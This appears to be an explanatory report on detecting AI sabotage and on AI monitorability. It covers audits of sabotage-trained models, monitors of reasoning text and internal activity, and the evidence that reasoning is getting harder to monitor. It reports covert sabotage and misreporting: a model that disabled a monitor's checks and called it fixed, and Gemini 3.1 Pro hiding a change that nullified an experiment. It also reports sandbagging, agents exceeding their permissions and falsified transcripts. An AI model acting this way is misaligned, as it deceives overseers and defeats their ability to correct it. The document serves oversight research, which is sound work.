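Before releasing a model, Anthropic audits it for harmful aims. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such an audit would notice a model working against the company. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to hide it. For comparison, they included two versions without sabotage training. When the researchers asked one of the sabotage-trained models to repair a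 safety monitor that kept crashing, it disabled the monitor's checks and reported the problem fixed.

An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test transcripts. A researcher who does the same job before real releases then had two hours to work out which models were saboteurs. He got all five right. He put the chance that a model was hostile at more than 97% for the saboteurs and less than 50% for the harmless models.

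The automated auditor did much worse by itself, identifying only one of the three saboteurs, even though it had correctly marked nearly all of the incriminating transcripts when it scored them one at a time. The evidence got lost when the auditor combined thousands of transcripts into a summary and a set of average scores. The human succeeded by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. This suggests that reviewers who rely on averages can miss a few alarming cases among many mildly odd ones.

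The auditor's task was harder than a real audit in some ways and easier in others. The two harmless models misbehaved more than the publicly released Claude models, which made the saboteurs harder to distinguish from them. If the comparison models had behaved better, the average scores would have exposed all three saboteurs. But the saboteurs also caused damage in some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them.

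These results don't show that an audit would catch subtle sabotage. All three models did something blatant at least sometimes, and those that the automated auditor missed had also stated their hostile intentions outright. A model that did only slightly worse work might never produce a transcript that was incriminating by itself, and one that recognised the audit could behave well until it was over. Treutlein and colleagues name both as problems for future work.

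Anthropic's February risk report describes an earlier test that points to the same gap. Anthropic's automated auditor found seven of the ten unusual behaviours that researchers had given to an older Claude model. One of the three it missed was holding back on research tasks in a way that could be mistaken for ordinary weakness.

### Models that hid changes without being told to

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for sabotage that nobody had requested. In one fictional scenario, the agent is the main research assistant on an AI company's safety project, and the project's leader has overruled its ethical objection to an experiment. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models and had another model, GPT-5.5, classify what happened.

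Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly interfered in 11 of its 20 runs. In the run the researchers describe most fully, it made a change that stopped the experiment from having any effect, then reported that the work had finished normally. It left the change out of its summary and admitted what it had done only when the project leader asked specific questions about what the run had used. The same model also sabotaged work in other fictional settings, including one where it was a cybersecurity agent.

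Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 acted covertly once in 20 runs, when it made an unauthorised backup without telling anyone. The other ten models did nothing covert in 200 runs.

Open interference was much more common. Nine of the models other than Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 5 to 13 of their 20 runs, but told the team. This is still a problem for the people in charge, but a reviewer can detect it much more easily, just by reading the agent's message.

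The rates are not estimates for ordinary work, and they are a poor basis for ranking the models. Lynch and colleagues developed the scenario by trial and error, mainly with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so a different scenario might have provoked one of the other models. The sample is also small. In 20 runs, a model that sabotaged covertly 10% of the time would have a 12% chance of never doing so.

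In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote that the scenario might be a test, more often than any other model did. It acted covertly in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, so there is little sign that it did so because it suspected a test and was playing along.

These cases are the best evidence here that a model may hide a harmful change on its own initiative, but they are weaker evidence that it would avoid detection. In the main example, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that it needed to "intervene subtly". A reviewer who read that would have known to check the experiment, but one who saw only the final summary and the normal-looking results would have had no obvious reason to.

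### Do the tests overstate or understate the danger?

Sabotage evaluations may overstate the danger, partly because the researchers pick the target, tell the agent to attack it and warn it that it is being monitored. An agent with its own harmful aim would have to find an opportunity and judge what reviewers could see. The reviewer in the February test was also a weaker model than the agent, and it worked alone. In real use, an agent might have to get past network security software and colleagues who read the code as well.

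Because these tests instruct models to hide harmful actions, they also can't show how often models would do so without being told to. In tests by Lynch and colleagues, ten of the 12 models never acted covertly, even in a scenario designed to tempt them into interfering. For most current models, then, a sabotage evaluation score measures how well the model can do something it rarely seems inclined to do.

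There are at least as many reasons to think the tests understate the danger. Light prompting may not bring out a model's best performance. Extra training on Opus 4.8 barely raised the unnoticed rate, which partly answers that objection, but it covered only one model and a few training methods. SHADE-Arena also requires a specific harmful task that the model either completes or doesn't. This makes the results easy to count but leaves out deliberately poor work, the kind of harm reviewers are least likely to recognise.

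A model might also deliberately underperform on tests. Anthropic looked for signs of this in 780 transcripts of Opus 4.8's dangerous-capability tests, such as those on biology and AI research. A researcher read the five most suspicious transcripts and found no clear case. But the search relied on signs in the model's written record. In the February card, Anthropic conceded that sufficiently subtle underperformance could easily go undetected if the model never wrote about it.

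A model may also behave differently because it knows it is being tested. In its February risk report, Anthropic calls this the biggest challenge for its alignment assessments. For Sonnet 5, the company measured such awareness by looking for telltale patterns in the model's internal activity and by asking the model afterwards how likely each transcript was to be a test. By both measures, Sonnet 5 could tell wholly invented scenarios from real coding sessions. The internal patterns didn't separate real sessions from test scenarios based on them, but the model's own ratings did to some extent. More realistic tests evidently help, although some dangerous situations have no real sessions to copy.

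A model that knows it is being tested might behave better because it thinks someone is watching, or it might agree to do harm because it thinks nothing is real. Researchers therefore can't correct for test awareness just by assuming that the true rate of harmful actions is higher than the measured one.

A high score is more trustworthy than a low one. Opus 4.6 completed the harmful task unnoticed in 46% of runs, which shows that it could do so with private planning and a weaker reviewer. A score near zero could have causes such as inability, refusal, poor prompting or deliberate restraint. The low scores for Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 are more believable because both models usually mentioned the harmful task in their reasoning, even though Opus 4.8 knew that the reviewer would read that reasoning and Sonnet 5 had instructions not to mention the task. A similar score would be harder to interpret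 for a model that rarely mentioned the task, and Mythos Preview was already close to that.

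## What can reviewers use when the surface shows nothing?

In Anthropic's February sabotage test, Claude Opus 4.6 went unnoticed far more often when it could plan in private than when the reviewer could read its reasoning. Private planning may also have helped the model do the task, but the gap suggests that a reviewer's success depends heavily on what they can see besides the model's actions. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines an AI system's monitorability as how well people can tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended from its actions, outputs and other available evidence.

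When the text of an action looks ordinary, reviewers can use the action's context, the agent's reasoning text and the model's internal activity, which is the numbers it computes as it works. Sometimes they also get lucky and a side effect reveals the harm, as when slow logins exposed the xz backdoor.

### The request, the destination and the possible loss

The command `git reset --hard` returns a project's files to their last committed version. It loses nothing if the programmer has committed everything, but it would erase two days of uncommitted work, usually for good. A reviewer who sees only the command can't tell which will happen, so Anthropic now shows its classifier the state of the project when asking it to judge a command like this.

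The three actions that auto mode stopped inside Anthropic, mentioned earlier, each depended on a different fact about the situation:

| What the reviewer has to know | What Claude tried to do | The fact that made it dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked, and for what | Set up a role with full control of a cloud account | The user had asked for read-only access to billing data |
| Where the data is going | Publish a report on a code-sharing site | The site was public, and Claude had turned to it only after an upload to an internal drive failed |
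| What would be lost | Stop processes on about 2,000 pods and delete others | Training jobs were still running on hundreds of the processors |

A reviewer can use these facts without knowing the agent's motive. Publishing the report would have leaked it whether Claude was being overeager, following an attacker's instructions or pursuing an aim of its own. Context is also harder to disguise than wording, because making a command look innocent doesn't make a public site private. However, Anthropic chose to publicise these cases, so they don't show how often its classifier misses such facts.

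In a two-week pilot, Apollo Research's synthetic attacks covered data theft, threats to safety and a broad set of other failures. Apollo then gave Anthropic recommendations and a set of attacks that had succeeded. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, including whether a repository is public and whether a project has uncommitted changes, and by adding rules for handling sensitive data.

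Apollo then retested the classifier on attacks Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but it now missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If the original classifier missed 120 of 1,000 attacks, the new version would miss 60 of those and about 18 of the other 880, or 7.8% in total. This is close to the published drop from 12% to 7%, which also counts the attacks Apollo had shared.

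The improvement on unseen attacks is good evidence that Anthropic did not just teach the classifier to recognise particular examples. Anthropic added the context and the new rules at the same time, so it is less clear how much of the improvement came from the context. Anthropic also gives no false alarm rate for the re-test, and a classifier can miss fewer attacks by blocking more of everything. As Anthropic points out, the 7% figure is not an estimate for ordinary work, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weak points.

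If the false alarm rate did stay the same, the change would make an alarm only slightly stronger evidence of an attack. The likelihood ratio of an alarm would rise by about 6%, since the classifier would catch 93% of attacks instead of 88%. The main benefit would be about 40% fewer missed attacks.

Context is least useful to reviewers when nobody has recorded the relevant fact, such as what the user wanted. It also does little to help them detect deliberately poor work.

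### What an agent's reasoning can reveal

A deliberate flaw and an accidental one can be exactly the same code, but an agent that planned the flaw may have written about the plan in its reasoning text, also called its chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argued that when models "think" in human language, people can check that text for an intent to misbehave. The paper also warned that this method, like every other known one, misses some misbehaviour, and that it might not remain possible.

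*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes why a model gave an answer from the steps it took to reach it. The reason for an answer can be worrying even when the answer itself is not dangerous. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro's covert interference with an experiment was visible in its reasoning but not in its summary.

Reasoning text can also give an early warning. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report on the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI estimated that its current system for monitoring reasoning text would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but the system was not running at the time. OpenAI made this estimate about its own system with hindsight, and the estimate doesn't show how many false alarms the system would have raised that month.

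A written plan to do harm is strong evidence because honest agents should rarely produce one. The absence of a plan is weaker evidence, and its value depends on the model. In Anthropic's May results, Opus 4.6 mentioned its harmful task in about 99% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while Claude Mythos Preview did so in about 21%. If real sabotage followed the same pattern and harmless runs never contained such a mention, finding none would have these likelihood ratios:

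- Opus 4.6: 0.01 / 1 = 0.01, which cuts the odds of sabotage to a hundredth.
- Mythos Preview: 0.79 / 1 = 0.79, which cuts them by only about a fifth.

An agent may also write about what it is doing without treating it as wrong. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that AISI tested models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. The models did not consistently admit to cheating. They described their behaviour as wrong in fewer than half of cases and often presented it as permitted. AISI found the cheating with an automated monitor, which it checked against examples that people had identified. It treats its counts as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases.

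A plausible excuse can mislead a reviewer who would have been suspicious of the action alone. That happened when one of Anthropic's monitors accepted Mythos 5's claim that it was attacking a simulation. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong.

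The record may not be accurate either. According to Henry, METR found that agents in the Hugging Face incident had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. All of these changes were small, but METR could not rule out that it had missed better-hidden ones.

### Models are doing more without writing it down

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that leading models were poor at controlling what appeared in their reasoning text. But by December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) had concluded from tests of unreleased models that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster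 than the researchers had expected.

A Chinese press report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of AISI's figures. AISI tested how much models can work out without writing anything down by giving them mathematics problems, rated by how long a strong competition student would need. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for the previous best model tested.

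AISI also found that recent models were better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though even recent models had difficulty doing this over tens of thousands of words. The tests used explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models do this in ordinary use.

Other developers report similar changes. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技, Google DeepMind has acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its predecessors, and OpenAI has found that its agents write noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor is watching.

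*AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) mentions a report in The Information that a new technique had improved Astra's performance and may have made its reasoning less transparent. OpenAI disputes the report. It agrees that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models but says this was not intentional. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) points out that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues that asked developers to measure and report this kind of change.

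Pachocki is also an author of OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which connects the trend to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers measure progress at this stage with perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts better. If the model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then:

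perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1 in 10 has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing at random among ten words each time. If it improves to 1 in 8, its perplexity falls to 8.

Wang, Low and their colleagues found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining are better at solving problems without written reasoning, and that some changes to a model's architecture also help. Later in training, a model can get better at controlling its reasoning text through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good results, or through training on text that other models wrote.

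Lower perplexity is one of developers' main goals, so these findings imply that monitorability can get worse even if nobody wants it to and no model has a reason to hide anything. draganover (2026) collects further evidence of the same correlation in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* and calls on all leading developers to publish their figures.

However, OpenAI describes both of its measures as imperfect proxies for monitorability. A model that can solve a mathematics problem without written working may still write out its reasoning in ordinary use. Sabotage over several hours is also a different kind of task from a self-contained problem, and may need more planning than a model can do without notes. 凤凰网科技 reports that AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when the misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. On this evidence, reasoning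 text is losing its value first for brief harmful acts that need little planning.

AISI's researchers see no sign that the trend will reverse by itself, but developers may be able to slow it. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning text is informative about its output. They measure this with mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

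mutual information = uncertainty about the output − uncertainty that remains after reading the reasoning

If four answers are equally likely and the reasoning determines which one the model will give, the mutual information between the reasoning and the answer is two bits. It is zero if all four are still equally likely given the reasoning.

The researchers tried this training on three test models whose reasoning had become less informative for different reasons, and monitorability improved in all three. In models without that problem, the training made unsafe responses easier to predict from the reasoning. These results are encouraging, but reasoning that predicts a model's actions well can still leave out the reasons for them. The training also encourages a model to write informative reasoning, but the model may still be able to complete tasks without it.

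### Reading a model's internal activity

A model still has to compute whatever it leaves out of its reasoning text. Researchers can record the numbers involved, called activations, but a person can't make sense of them directly. To interpret them, researchers can train a small detector, called a probe, to recognise a pattern that accompanies a particular behaviour, or they can translate the activations into ordinary language.

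Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool of the second sort, developed at Anthropic. It uses two copies of the model under study. One learns to turn a set of activations into a written description, and the other learns to rebuild the activations from that description alone. The researchers train the two together to make the rebuilt activations match the originals as closely as possible. A close match should be harder to achieve if the description leaves out important information.

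During Anthropic's audit of Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. This is valuable for sabotage evaluations, because a model may recognise a test without showing it in its actions or reasoning text. In a separate experiment, AI investigators with the tool were better than those without it at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model.

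However, the training doesn't require the descriptions to be true. The two copies only need shared wording that lets one reconstruct what the other was given, and a misleading description might sometimes be enough for that. The researchers therefore checked their audit findings with other methods.

Probes have had some success detecting models that cheat to get credit for a task, which is more common than sabotage. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal during this kind of cheating, and probes that can detect it in real time. Goodfire sells tools for studying models' internal activity, so it has an interest in the result. The signal is also weaker evidence than the title suggests, because a pattern that accompanies cheating doesn't by itself show that the model knows it is cheating. A probe for cheating might not respond to sabotage, which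 is so much rarer that researchers have few natural examples for training a probe.

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, has recently moved towards this kind of practical use. Lindsey says the team used to focus on fully understanding models' internal mechanisms, and now gives priority to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Lindsey also considers it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect internal activity, because models may come to do more of their thinking without writing it down.

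Because harmful actions are rare, such monitors would have to be very accurate to serve as the main safeguard. Suppose that one action in 10,000 is harmful and a monitor catches 80% of the harmful ones. For at least half of its alarms to be correct, it could raise no more than one false alarm per 12,500 harmless actions, a rate of 0.008%. Auto mode's published false alarm rate of 0.4% is 50 times as high. A monitor with a higher rate can still be useful if a false alarm only prompts a second look, but a company could hardly shut down an agent at every alarm.

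Many reviewers also lack access to this evidence. Someone who uses a commercial coding agent can read its commands and diffs, but normally only the developer can record the model's activations. Even the developer may be unable to record them later. Henry notes that METR could not run the main model from the Hugging Face incident during its investigation, and that OpenAI said its own researchers could not either. The investigators relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts.

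An imperfect monitor of internal activity could still add a lot if it caught cases that other checks miss. Suppose a check based on context misses 7% of harmful actions and an internal monitor misses 40%. If their misses are unrelated, only 2.8% of harmful actions will get past both. If the internal monitor catches only actions that the other check also catches, the figure stays at 7%. A second check can add little. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, for example, adding a person to auto mode would have caught less than one percentage point more of the dangerous commands. Internal activity is a very different kind of evidence from a command's text, so there is reason to hope that an internal monitor would overlap less with other checks, but AISI cautions that the limits of many monitoring techniques are still poorly understood.
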